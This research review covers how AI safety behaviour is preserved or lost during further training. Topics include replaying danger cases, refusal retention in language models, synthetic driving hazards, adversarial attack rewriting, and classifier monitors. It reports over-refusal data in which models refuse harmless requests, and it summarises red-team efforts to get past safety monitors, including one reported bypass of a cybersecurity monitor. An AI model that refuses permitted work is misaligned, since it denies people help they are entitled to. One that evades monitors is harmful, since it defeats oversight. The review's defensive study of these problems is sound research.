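In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the operator had failed to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works.

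This differs from the low-prevalence effect in the laboratory, where people look at the image and still miss the target. Long periods without danger may have encouraged the operator to look away, but boredom or trust in the car may have too, and we can't separate these causes from a single crash.

An experiment on people who supervise AI agents could separate the effects of rarity, fatigue and trust in automation. Reviewers would check records of an agent's actions, with dangerous actions in half of the records for one group and in 1% for the other. Some reviewers in each group would also see an automated monitor's verdict. A difference in the groups' miss rates from the start would suggest an effect of rarity. If reviewers missed more as the session went on, that would suggest fatigue. Extra misses when the monitor had wrongly called an action safe would suggest trust in automation. The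 researchers would also have to count false alarms to tell whether reviewers had lost the ability to recognise danger or had only become less willing to report it.

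## Does replaying old danger cases keep a safe behaviour alive?

Replaying old danger cases can preserve a safe behaviour, and in language models a few hundred stored examples are often enough. Results for agents are more mixed. The repeated practice can also make a learner too cautious in harmless situations.

### A separate memory for danger

Lipton and colleagues designed a method called *intrinsic fear* to stop the relapses they had seen in deep Q-networks. It adds a second network, a classifier that learns to recognise states only a few moves from a catastrophe.

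1. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the program saves the last few states in a danger store and the earlier ones in a safe store. A setting called the *fear radius* fixes how many states count as dangerous.
2. After every turn, the classifier trains on a batch that is half danger states, with the label 1, and half safe states, with the label 0.
3. The program multiplies the classifier's output by a *fear factor* and subtracts the result from the Q-network's learning target.

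For an ordinary move, the target becomes

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $s'$ is the state after the move, $F(s')$ is the classifier's output, between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is the fear factor. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this $\lambda$ doesn't shrink when the agent behaves safely. It rises from zero to its full value early in training and stays there.

The danger store never discards a state, which takes little memory because catastrophes are rare. Half of every batch comes from this store, however long ago the last catastrophe happened, so the classifier doesn't run short of dangerous examples as the agent improves. The Q-network can also learn from near misses. In the hill game, a step towards the edge now lowers the target even if the player doesn't fall, so the agent can relearn caution without an accident.

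The half-and-half batches make the classifier overestimate danger. Suppose one state in 1,000 is dangerous, and a position is ten times as common among dangerous states as among safe ones. The true chance of danger there is about 1%, but a classifier trained on equal numbers of each would estimate 91%. With a fear factor of 40, the penalty is then about 36 points instead of 0.4. The overestimate keeps the signal strong when danger is rare, but it can also keep an agent away from places that are nearly always safe.

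In the hill game, Lipton and colleagues used a fear factor of 40 and a fear radius of 5, and every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. They also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. The agents with intrinsic fear scored higher in all three, but not always because they remembered a danger better. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary agent never scored in the time allowed, so it had no skill to forget. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the agents with intrinsic fear died about as often as the ordinary ones. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agents with intrinsic fear may have been trading lives for points.

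### How much reward can fear cost?

Lipton and colleagues also prove a limit on the reward an agent gives up. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best ordinary policy $\pi^*$ spends at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its time in the danger zone. If $\eta$ is the average reward per turn, the best policy under intrinsic fear, $\tilde\pi$, satisfies

$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \ge \eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon$$

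Intrinsic fear lowers the old best policy's reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$, because the penalty is at most $\lambda$ and applies at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. The new best policy earns at least as much as the old one under the same penalties. Its real reward is at least as high as its penalised reward, because the penalty can only reduce reward, so its real reward is at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ below the old policy's.

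In the hill game, $\lambda$ is 40. If the best player spends one turn in 1,000 near the edge, the loss is at most 0.04 per turn, or about 4% of what a player earns by hovering at 0.9. If the best player spends one turn in 40 there, the limit is 1, the whole range of possible rewards, so the guarantee rules out no possible loss. Intrinsic fear therefore suits dangers that a good policy can stay well away from. It is less suited to racing, where the fastest line often runs close to the edge of the track.

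This guarantee limits lost reward, not the number of catastrophes, and it assumes an accurate classifier. A second theorem allows for classifier errors and shows that the extra loss shrinks as the classifier gets more examples, but it assumes those examples come from the states the agent now visits. In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues add a term for the mismatch between the examples and the visited states when the policy changes. An agent that has learned to avoid danger has this mismatch, since its stored danger states come from older and worse policies.

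### Replaying accidents is not always enough

Extra training on catastrophic states did not help Lipton and colleagues' ordinary DQN. They suspect this is because an agent needs to learn about the danger zone as well as the catastrophe.

Ferguson and Law also saw no gain in average reward when they replayed the starting points of earlier crashes, although their simulated vehicle became more cautious.

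That result is weaker evidence against replay than it seems, partly because the average score can stay the same when crashes fall. The vehicle earned 1 point for reaching its target, lost 1 for a collision, and earned about 0 if it did neither. A vehicle that reached the target in 80% of episodes and crashed in 10% would average 0.7. If caution cut both figures by five percentage points, the average would still be 0.7, with half as many crashes. Ferguson and Law also restarted episodes from the beginning rather than from just before the crash. Because one obstacle moved at random, the same start could easily lead to a harmless episode the second time. They call their version naive and suggest that a better one might work.

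Replay can help an agent. The racing driver left the track less than half as often once its training always included the seconds around earlier exits.

### Three ways to replay a refusal

For a language model, the danger cases are harmful requests, which a developer can store with suitable answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested three ways to use these stored examples while training Llama and Mistral on the same sequences of code, summary and science-question tasks that had weakened their refusals. They added 500 replay examples to the 5,000 examples for each task. Of the 500, 350 were harmful requests with refusals, and 150 were harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers.

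They trained the models to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{answers}} + \alpha\,\text{mean}\big[(z_\theta - z_{\text{old}})^2\big]$$

$L_{\text{answers}}$ is low when the model gives the stored answers a high probability. In the last term, $z_\theta$ and $z_{\text{old}}$ are the scores that the current and original models give to every possible next fragment of text. A model turns these scores, called *logits*, into probabilities.

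With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, the model learns the supplied answers. With $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, it learns only to match the original model's outputs on the replay examples. This second method comes from *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, in which Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) saved a network's outputs at different points in training to keep its later outputs consistent with them. The third method sets both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1.

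The table gives averages over three task orders. Over-refusal is the share of 500 harmless but dangerous-looking requests that the model refused, so it is much higher than the rate in ordinary use.

| Training | Mistral harmful compliance | Mistral over-refusal | Llama harmful compliance | Llama over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tasks | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks without replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
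| Replay with supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Replay with output matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Replay with both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

All three methods prevented the rise in harmful compliance, but supplied answers changed the old behaviour rather than preserving it. Mistral initially complied with more than half of the harmful requests and ended at 1.0%, so the replay examples taught it to refuse requests it used to accept. Output matching, the better test of preservation, kept both of Llama's rates within three percentage points of where they started.

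Matching preserves the old model's faults because the old model supplies the target. The two models are identical at the start of training, so the matching term is zero. Once training on the tasks changes the new model, the term pulls it back towards the original. It never pushes Mistral to refuse a request that the original would have accepted. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 500 examples, keeping only harmful requests that the original model refused and harmless ones that it answered. Matching on these examples still left most of the harmful compliance on other requests in place.

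The supplied answers work differently because they aren't in the model's own words. A model that already refuses a stored request can still lower $L_{\text{answers}}$ by making the supplied refusal more probable, which can also make it more likely to refuse other requests.

Supplied answers may also change how a model refuses. Earlier research found that a single direction in a model's internal signals can control refusal, so Ruellan and Benavides-Prado located this direction in each trained model and removed it. In Llama, this eliminated 71% of refusals after output matching but only 6% after training on supplied answers. In Mistral, the figures were closer, at 32% and 19%. The Llama model trained on supplied answers may have learned a partly new way to refuse, although the old mechanism may instead have moved to a layer or direction the researchers didn't test.

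### Why does practice at refusing spread?

Supplied answers raised Mistral's over-refusal from 13.0% to 66.4%. Llama had little room to get worse on this test, but its over-refusal on an easier set of harmless requests rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. Output matching kept it at 4.5%, and using both methods gave 10.5%.

Without replay, Mistral's refusal rate on the small set of harmful OR-Bench requests fell from 72% to 15%, but replay with supplied answers raised it to 99%. These figures and the over-refusal rates can be used to calculate sensitivity, the signal detection measure of how well Mistral tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Sensitivity was about 1.7 at the start, 0.7 without replay and 1.9 with supplied answers. This suggests that replay with supplied answers preserved Mistral's ability to tell the two apart. Most of the over-refusal came from a lower threshold for refusing.

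Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, explain how refusal training can make a model more likely to refuse harmless requests. Suppose a model is trained to refuse a request for help making a video in which actors pretend to be satisfied customers. The request also contains harmless wording, such as "Can you help me" and "create a video", which the model learns to associate with refusal too. Xue and colleagues call such harmless cues *refusal triggers*.

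In one test, GPT-4o rewrote harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep everything else. Before refusal training, a Llama model without the usual safety training refused 4% of these rewritten requests. After training only on harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused all the rewritten requests. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%, though this fell to 45% for rewrites that shared less with the originals.

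The harmless examples therefore need to resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions with only 248 harmless examples they made from the refusal triggers.

| Harmless examples used in refusal training | Refused hard harmless requests | Refused school mathematics problems | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 16.8% | 0% | 85.7% |
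| About 22,000 general instructions | 99.9% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched examples | 59.2% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

The matched examples almost eliminated refusals of mathematics problems, but the model still refused most of the hard harmless requests. It also complied with harmful requests more often. A program counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so it could have missed refusals that were worded differently.

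Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found a similar trade-off when they changed the mix of replay examples. They trained Mistral with both replay methods on two task orders, using 250 harmful and 250 harmless examples instead of 350 and 150. In one order, over-refusal fell from 58.8% to 48.0%, but harmful compliance rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. In the other, over-refusal fell from 64.6% to 50.0%, and harmful compliance rose from 6.7% to 7.9%. Their harmless examples looked suspicious but weren't matched to the harmful ones in the store. Xue and colleagues' results suggest that pairing each harmful example with a harmless version of the same request might reduce over-refusal further, but neither group tested this in replay.

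### One new task or several

Output matching left Mistral complying with 46.7% of harmful requests, but it looks much better in an earlier test from *Unforgotten Safety*. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples, half harmful requests and half harmless ones. They then trained the model on mathematics or code, with stored safety examples equal to 5% of the task data. The table shows the model's average compliance with harmful requests across three test sets, and the share of task problems it solved.

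| Protection | Harmful compliance after mathematics | Mathematics solved | Harmful compliance after code | Code solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Output matching on stored cases | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Removing conflicting updates | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Matching internal signals on new data | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |

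The two results for output matching agree once we account for the original models. Alssum and colleagues matched the outputs of a model that had just learned to refuse, while Ruellan and Benavides-Prado matched those of a version of Mistral that accepted most harmful requests. Developers should therefore fix a model's safety faults before using output matching.

The method in the third row, A-GEM, stores refusals without training on them directly. If an update for the new task would make the stored refusals less probable, A-GEM removes the conflicting part of the update. It works well when the new data are harmless. When Alssum and colleagues made a tenth of the mathematics data harmful, harmful compliance rose to 16.6% under A-GEM, compared with 2.3% under output matching.

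In the runs with harmful data, output matching with only 50 stored examples limited harmful compliance to 3.5%, compared with 76.7% with no protection. Over-refusal in these runs was 14.4% with output matching on 250 examples and 1.3% with no protection. Alssum and colleagues don't report the model's over-refusal before the tasks, so we can't tell whether output matching increased it or only preserved it.

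Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, studied a longer sequence, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code. They measured safety as the average of scores for refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias. Their method combines three kinds of protection.

First, it uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in weight space that matter most for safe answers. About eight directions per layer capture 90% of the variation. It then removes most of each task update $g$ that lies along them:

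$$\tilde g = g - V V^{\top} g$$

The columns of $V$ are the protected directions, so $VV^\top g$ is the part of the update that would change them. The method relaxes this rule in layers that matter less for safety. It also matches the previous model's output probabilities on the safety examples. After each task, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests and replays safety examples for 200 steps if the refusal rate has dropped by more than 5%. It needed this replay after only three of the 15 tasks in five runs.

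The average safety score fell from 91.4 to 85.2 with SafeAnchor and to 43.6 with no protection. Removing the conflicting part of each update accounted for most of the protection, and a version that did only this scored 82.4. Output matching added 1.3 points and occasional replay added another 1.5. SafeAnchor also kept most of the benefit of the new training, with an average task score of 61.4 compared with 62.7 for ordinary training.

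Even so, safety kept falling by about two points per task, reaching 81.6 after two more tasks, in finance and science. Occasional replay restored the refusal rate whenever it fell too far, but the combined method only slowed the decline.

Guo and colleagues also tried mixing 10% safety data into every task, close to the proportion that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used, but the score was only 64.8. The two studies used different safety data and measures, and refusal examples may do little to improve truthfulness or reduce bias. Guo and colleagues also set the replay trigger at 95% of 91.4, as if the combined score were a refusal rate, which makes it harder to tell how much of the decline came from refusals. They report no test of over-refusal, so SafeAnchor may have kept its high score partly by refusing more harmless requests.

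### When nobody can keep the old data

Developers may have to delete old examples for privacy reasons, or may receive a model without its safety data. They can still try to protect the weights that produce the safe behaviour. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced, measures the importance of weight $i$ by

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

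This is the average squared effect of a small change in that weight on the log-probability of an answer $y$ to an input $x$ from an earlier task. Once a developer has computed these numbers, they no longer need the old data.

The developer has to compute the importance values while danger cases are still available. If an agent measures importance on its own recent experience after it has learned to avoid danger, almost none of the examples involve danger. The weights behind its caution may then look unimportant, and EWC will let them change.

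EWC can also underestimate the importance of a very reliable behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability $p$, and one weight directly sets the log-odds of refusal. The importance of this weight is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the model refuses half the time but only about 0.001 when it refuses 99.9% of the time. Small changes to the weight have little effect at 99.9%, but large ones are serious. If refusals fell from 99.9% to 50%, EWC's approximation would estimate the KL divergence at 0.024, but the true value is 0.69, nearly 30 times as large.

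This may be one reason why EWC did poorly in both language-model studies. In the tests by Alssum and colleagues, harmful compliance was still 44.8% after mathematics training. It was 8.7% after code training, but the model learned much less about code. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, EWC raised the final safety score only from 43.6 to 52.1. Simulated robots did keep to a speed limit in the tests by Coursey and colleagues, but mainly when the reward still penalised speeding.

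Luo and colleagues avoid measuring importance on old data at all. Their method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), compares the weights before and after each task and protects the ones that moved most. They argue that, for a weight $k$, the expected squared movement is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta\theta_k)^2\big] = \eta^2\sigma_A^2\,C_k F_k$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma_A^2$ is the average squared advantage, $F_k$ is the weight's importance and $C_k$ is a factor that depends on the details of training. If $C_k$ is similar for most weights, the ones that moved most are also the most important.

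During the next task, CPO adds a penalty proportional to the total distance the protected weights move. A squared penalty, as in EWC, barely discourages very small changes, so thousands of them can add up. CPO's penalty discourages small and large changes equally, which keeps most protected weights almost still.

In the visual reasoning tests, the 4-billion-parameter model ended with an average accuracy of 67.3% under CPO, compared with 55.9% under the best of the other reward methods. Protecting the same number of weights at random gave 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered. Using a squared penalty on the selected weights gave 57.4%.

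None of these tasks involved refusals, and CPO could miss a safe behaviour that a model already had. If a model always refuses a harmful request, all the advantages are zero and the request doesn't change the weights, so CPO wouldn't identify any to protect. A developer would have to find the relevant weights by comparing the model before and after safety training.

Another option is to match the old model on the new data. In the last row of the table from Alssum and colleagues, this method keeps the model's internal signals on mathematics or code problems close to those of the safe model. Harmful compliance stayed below 5%, even though the method stores no harmful requests. This is surprising because Luo and colleagues argue that staying close to an old model on new prompts doesn't reliably preserve its behaviour on old ones. The method may have worked because training on one harmless task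 changed the model only a little. When a fifth of the mathematics data was harmful, harmful compliance rose to 55.6%.

### How much rehearsal is enough?

A simple model can show how accidents and rehearsal might balance. It is an invented illustration, and no study has fitted it to data. Let $p$ be the chance that an agent fails in an episode. Suppose that drift raises the log-odds of failure by $a$ in every episode, and each danger lesson lowers them by $b$. If every failure gives one lesson, the expected change per episode is

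$$\Delta \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - bp$$

The two effects balance when $p = a/b$. With $a = 0.0012$ and $b = 0.1$, the agent settles at a failure rate of 0.012, or one failure every 83 episodes. I chose these values to reproduce the rate of attempts in the Pong experiment, so the match isn't evidence for the model.

Now suppose that the agent also rehearses at a rate of $r$ lessons per episode. The balance moves to

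$$p = \frac{a}{b} - r$$

Each replayed danger case takes the place of one real failure. Replaying one case every 167 episodes halves the failure rate to 0.006, and replaying one every 83 episodes reduces it to zero. If the agent learns only half as much from a replayed case as from a real failure, it needs twice as many replays.

In the model, a period without accidents can also hide a rising failure rate. Suppose an agent without rehearsal starts with a failure rate of 0.0001. The rate takes about 4,000 episodes to reach 0.006, and the agent has on average only 0.2 accidents in the first 1,000. Most agents would therefore have no accidents in those 1,000 episodes, although their failure rate would have tripled by the end of them.

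One assumption is that the drift always goes towards danger at the same speed, whereas real updates may also strengthen caution or cancel out. Another is that every lesson has the same effect, even if the agent already handles the case well. This second assumption is clearly wrong under GRPO, so the rate $r$ should count only groups that contain both safe and unsafe answers.

The assumption that the benefit of rehearsal grows in proportion to its amount may also be wrong. In Alssum and colleagues' runs with harmful data, the first 50 rehearsal examples cut harmful compliance from 76.7% to 3.5%, and another 200 reduced it only to 2.3%. However, their models trained on fixed datasets and never learned from their own failures, so the upkeep model doesn't describe those runs directly.

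If rehearsal exceeds $a/b$, the log-odds of failure keep falling in this model, and the agent becomes more cautious without limit. Replay with supplied answers carries this risk. Output matching acts more like a pull toward the old log-odds, with a strength of $k$ times the distance from them. The log-odds then settle $a/k$ above their old level. With $k = 0.01$, an agent that used to fail 1% of the time would settle at about 1.1%. Matching would also pull the agent back if it became more cautious than before, so it can limit over-refusal but can't repair an agent that was unsafe to begin with.

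## Can artificial danger cases stand in for real ones?

Artificial danger cases can replace many real ones in training, but most of the evidence comes from simulators and staged attacks. Stored cases cover only dangers that somebody has recorded, and a learner may soon find them easy. Artificial cases can include dangers the learner has never met, and developers can make the cases harder as the learner improves.

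### Making rare crashes common

Drivers in the US have about 1.9 crashes per million miles. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, point out that showing an automated car is as safe as a human driver could take hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving. They built a simulator in which the other cars mostly drive normally but occasionally make a dangerous move. A neural network learns when to make these moves.

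Crashes are far too common in this simulator, so each one has to count for less. If a sequence of events $x$ has probability $P(x)$ on real roads and $q(x)$ in the simulator, its weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one real trip in 10,000, and the simulator makes this happen on half of test trips. A test trip with a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 1,000 tests produce 25 crashes, all after cut-ins, the estimated crash rate is 25 × 0.0002/1,000, or five per million trips. Ordinary driving would take about five million trips to produce 25 crashes.

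Feng and colleagues tried their method on 400-metre drives along a simulated two-lane highway. The car crashed on about 1.6 in 10 million drives in natural traffic and 3.2 in 1,000 in the dangerous version, about 20,000 times as often. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, they needed 190 million natural drives but only about 91,000 dangerous ones. They also tested a real car in simulated traffic on two test tracks.

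Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the dangerous drives as in the natural ones, but the number of tests fell only by a factor of about 2,100 because the crashes had unequal weights. The 190 million natural drives would contain about 30 crashes, and the 91,000 dangerous drives about 290. A few heavily weighted crashes can dominate an estimate. In the cut-in example, one crash on a trip without a cut-in would have a weight of about 2, as much as 10,000 of the other crashes combined, and would raise the estimate from five per million trips to two per thousand. The method is therefore efficient only if the simulator often produces the kinds of crash that matter on real roads.

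The stand-in models that engineers use to design these tests may also fail in different situations from the real car. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a way to adjust the tests by learning where the models and the car differ most.

### Why rarity makes learning harder

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes something close to the data half of the starvation loop. As a car becomes safer, it meets fewer dangerous events to learn from, so further improvement becomes harder. The paper calls the general problem the *curse of rarity*.

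They prove a result about noise in training. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the data is dangerous and the rest has no average effect on the direction of learning. If updates are about equally large on both kinds of data, then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\,\sigma^2_{\text{danger}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{all}}$ is the variance of the updates when training uses all the data, and $\sigma^2_{\text{danger}}$ is the variance when it uses only the dangerous part. If one example in a million is dangerous, ordinary data make the updates at least a million times noisier.

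Feng and colleagues used this idea to train the network that controls the other cars. In one task, they discarded the 99.3% of steps in which no crash was likely. The network then learned to cause crashes, while an identical network trained on all the data made no progress.

Ordinary data may have no average effect on a network that learns to cause crashes, but it does affect some other learners. In the hill game, ordinary steps taught the agent that higher was better, which eventually led it over the edge. The curse of rarity explains why a safe behaviour is hard to learn, but for the learner to forget it, something must also change the behaviour afterwards.

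Adding more crashes to the data may not be enough to teach a driver. Liu and Feng (2022) noted in an earlier version of their paper that the driver also needs near misses in which it avoided a crash, because comparing the two shows which action worked.

Developers also have to decide whether to weight artificial crashes during training to match how often real crashes happen. With this weighting, the driver learns to estimate risk accurately, but crashes influence its training only as much as they would at their real frequency. Without it, the training signal from crashes stays strong, but the driver learns to greatly overestimate the danger it will meet.

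### Do drivers learn from generated dangers?

Feng and colleagues left training an automated car for later work. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) took up that task in *CriticalScenes*, using recordings of ordinary city driving. They rebuilt the scenes as editable 3D models, moved one of the other cars onto a collision course, and calculated a safe swerving or braking response. Of 1,060 attempts, 979 produced a physically possible threat and 188 passed all the quality checks.

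They then trained two driving systems, SparseDrive and UniAD, on 100 of these scenes mixed with 100 ordinary ones. They tested both in NeuroNCAP, a separate simulator in which the system's own steering and braking affect what happens next. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, but UniAD improved only modestly.

UniAD had become much better at predicting the safe path in artificial scenes it had not trained on, but this helped only a little when it drove. SparseDrive chooses from a fixed set of paths, and the researchers had added nine evasive ones to the original 18, so it may have needed better options as well as more training.

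SparseDrive did best after two passes through the data and got worse with further training. Theocharous and colleagues reported the results after the second pass, which may make the improvement look slightly larger than it is. NeuroNCAP also uses scenes from the same collection of recordings, so the test provides little evidence about driving on real roads.

How well a danger case works also depends on the learner. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that each driving system improved most on scenes designed to make that system fail.

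However, a scene can be too hard. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, explain that many generators try only to cause collisions, some of which are impossible to avoid. Every action then leads to the same large penalty, so the driver can't learn which action is better and may just become timid. The problem resembles a GRPO group in which all eight answers are harmful. At the other extreme, scenes from a fixed collection become too easy as the driver improves.

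Mei and colleagues trained their generator to prefer dangers that a competent driver could escape. A second network predicted the current driver's chance of success in each scene, and they used its predictions to choose scenes that matched the driver's weaknesses. The driver needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than with a baseline method. It also had fewer collisions and completed more of its routes, in both normal and dangerous traffic. These results are evidence against the worry in *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) that training on attacks may prepare a driver mainly for worst cases.

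### Opponents for language models

A trained opponent can supply a language model with new danger cases. In *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), one model learned to rewrite harmful requests so that a second model would answer them. The second model then learned to refuse the rewrites.

In principle, this restores the contrast that GRPO needs. When the model nearly always refuses a request, a group of its answers rarely includes both refusals and compliance. If the opponent finds a version that the model refuses half the time, nearly every group includes both.

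In practice, the opponent was too successful. The original defender refused nearly all direct requests and answered nearly all successful rewrites, so most groups in both sets contained only refusals or only compliant answers. GRPO still raised the defender's refusal rate on the rewrites from 0% to 48%. To raise it further, the researchers sampled many answers to each rewrite and trained the defender to imitate the best refusal. If it had produced no refusal, another model wrote one. They mixed in ordinary harmless requests to limit over-refusal.

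Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the defender against five families of attack that it had not trained on. Refusals scored 0, and harmful answers scored up to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing ones. The average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a drop of 43.2%. The defender did less well against an attacker that kept adjusting to its refusals, and one kind of attack became slightly more successful on one of the two test sets.

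An otherwise identical defender that trained on a single established family of attacks achieved a drop of only 28.6%. Each defender trained on attacks collected in advance, so this comparison is better evidence for the value of varied cases than for the value of a changing opponent. The evidence that a changing opponent helps is that the drop reached 76% after three rounds, although each round added less than the one before.

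In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained one model as both attacker and defender, whereas other studies train a separate model for each role. They rewarded the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and, separately, for giving a safe final answer. This gives it regular practice at recovering from a dangerous line of thought. They also tested four existing models, which rarely explored such ideas and tended to give more harmful final answers when they did.

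The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model balanced safety and over-refusal better than other open models of its type and size. An early version used a combined reward for the reasoning and the answer. Its reasoning became more harmful than the exercise required, even on harmless requests, and its answers to those requests became less helpful. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately solved this.

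### Supplying the safe answer

When all of a model's answers to a request are harmful, developers can supply a safe one. Chen and colleagues do this by adding a term to the GRPO objective for harmful requests:

$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Here $y^*$ is a safe reference answer with $T$ fragments, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. Training raises the probability of the reference answer even if the model's own eight answers all score the same.

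The full method also filters the model's answers, keeping from each group the pairs whose advantages differ most. It uses different rewards for harmful and harmless requests and adds the extra KL penalty on harmless ones.

On Qwen3-4B, the average error across three tests of harmful compliance and one of over-refusal was 22.58% at the start, 24.94% after plain GRPO and 1.69% with the full method. The increase after GRPO came entirely from one test, where harmful compliance rose from 8% to 32%; it fell on the other two. ThinkSafe, which trains the model to imitate safe answers, reduced the average to 5.05%. Since Chen and colleagues took their reference answers from ThinkSafe's data, imitation alone can probably produce most of the improvement.

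Parts of the method were removed from training on the larger Qwen3-8B to see what each contributed. "Safe samples" means the share of sampled answers to harmful prompts that were safe.

| Version | Safety error | Over-refusal | Safe samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 5.16% | 10.20% | 24.3% |
| Filter and reference answers | 2.36% | 14.40% | 49.7% |
| Everything except reference answers | 4.68% | 1.60% | 50.4% |
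| Everything except the filter | 5.42% | 1.40% | 50.5% |
| Full method | 1.88% | 1.20% | 50.6% |

Chen and colleagues credit the reference answers with restoring the missing signal, because adding them to the filter doubled the share of safe samples. But the full method without reference answers had just as many safe samples, so other parts of the method can have the same effect. Removing the filter also increased the error more than removing the reference answers did. The reference answers raised over-refusal from 10.2% to 14.4%, and the different rewards and extra KL penalty account for most of the fall that followed.

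The error column needs caution because the 2.36% in its second row cannot be a four-test average. Over-refusal of 14.4% would by itself add 3.6 points to that average.

### Monitors trained on generated examples

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers learn from examples that language models generate from a written set of rules, the *constitution*. Developers can change what the classifiers detect by rewriting the rules and generating new examples, without waiting for anyone to attempt something dangerous.

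Cunningham and colleagues tested this against people trying to get past the monitor. They counted an attack as a high-risk failure if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found one such failure in about 198,000 attempts on the newest system, which flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and 13 in 695,000 attempts on an older design. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none, so the newer system's advantage could be luck.

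These figures are not miss rates, because a tester may make hundreds of attempts while developing one attack. In a separate test that comes closer to measuring a miss rate, Cunningham and colleagues collected about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information. Their best small classifier, which reads signals inside the model, let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. The test used only exchanges from people whose attacks had never been in the training data, which suggests that some other people's attacks had been. The classifier may therefore have learned from real attacks as well as generated examples.

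Anthropic has accepted many more false alarms for its newer models. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* cites Anthropic's early figure that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to another model for any reason.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Switches on biology questions fell by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but it gives no miss rate. Raising the alarm threshold would also have reduced false alarms, so without the miss rate outsiders cannot tell how much better the classifier became at separating harmful requests from harmless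 ones.

A newly discovered danger can also lead to more false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity monitor. Within about three weeks of the model's launch, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that the later Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but still more than Opus 5, a less capable model.

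### Learning the marks of an artificial case

An artificial case can differ from a real one in ways unrelated to danger, and a learner may pick up on those differences. In threat image projection, for example, some of the stored weapon images look unrealistic to airport screeners. Theocharous and colleagues used software to repair missing areas and misshapen cars in their edited driving scenes. If any flaws remain, a network could learn that a badly drawn car is the one to avoid.

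The CHASE defender learned a misleading sign of this kind. Many of the opponent's requests had fictional settings, and the defender came to refuse harmless requests with similar settings. It refused none of 100 everyday requests, but complied with only 44.4% of 250 harmless requests that could look suspicious. It complied with 8% of harmless requests about games or fiction. Its score on a test of general conversation also fell, from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

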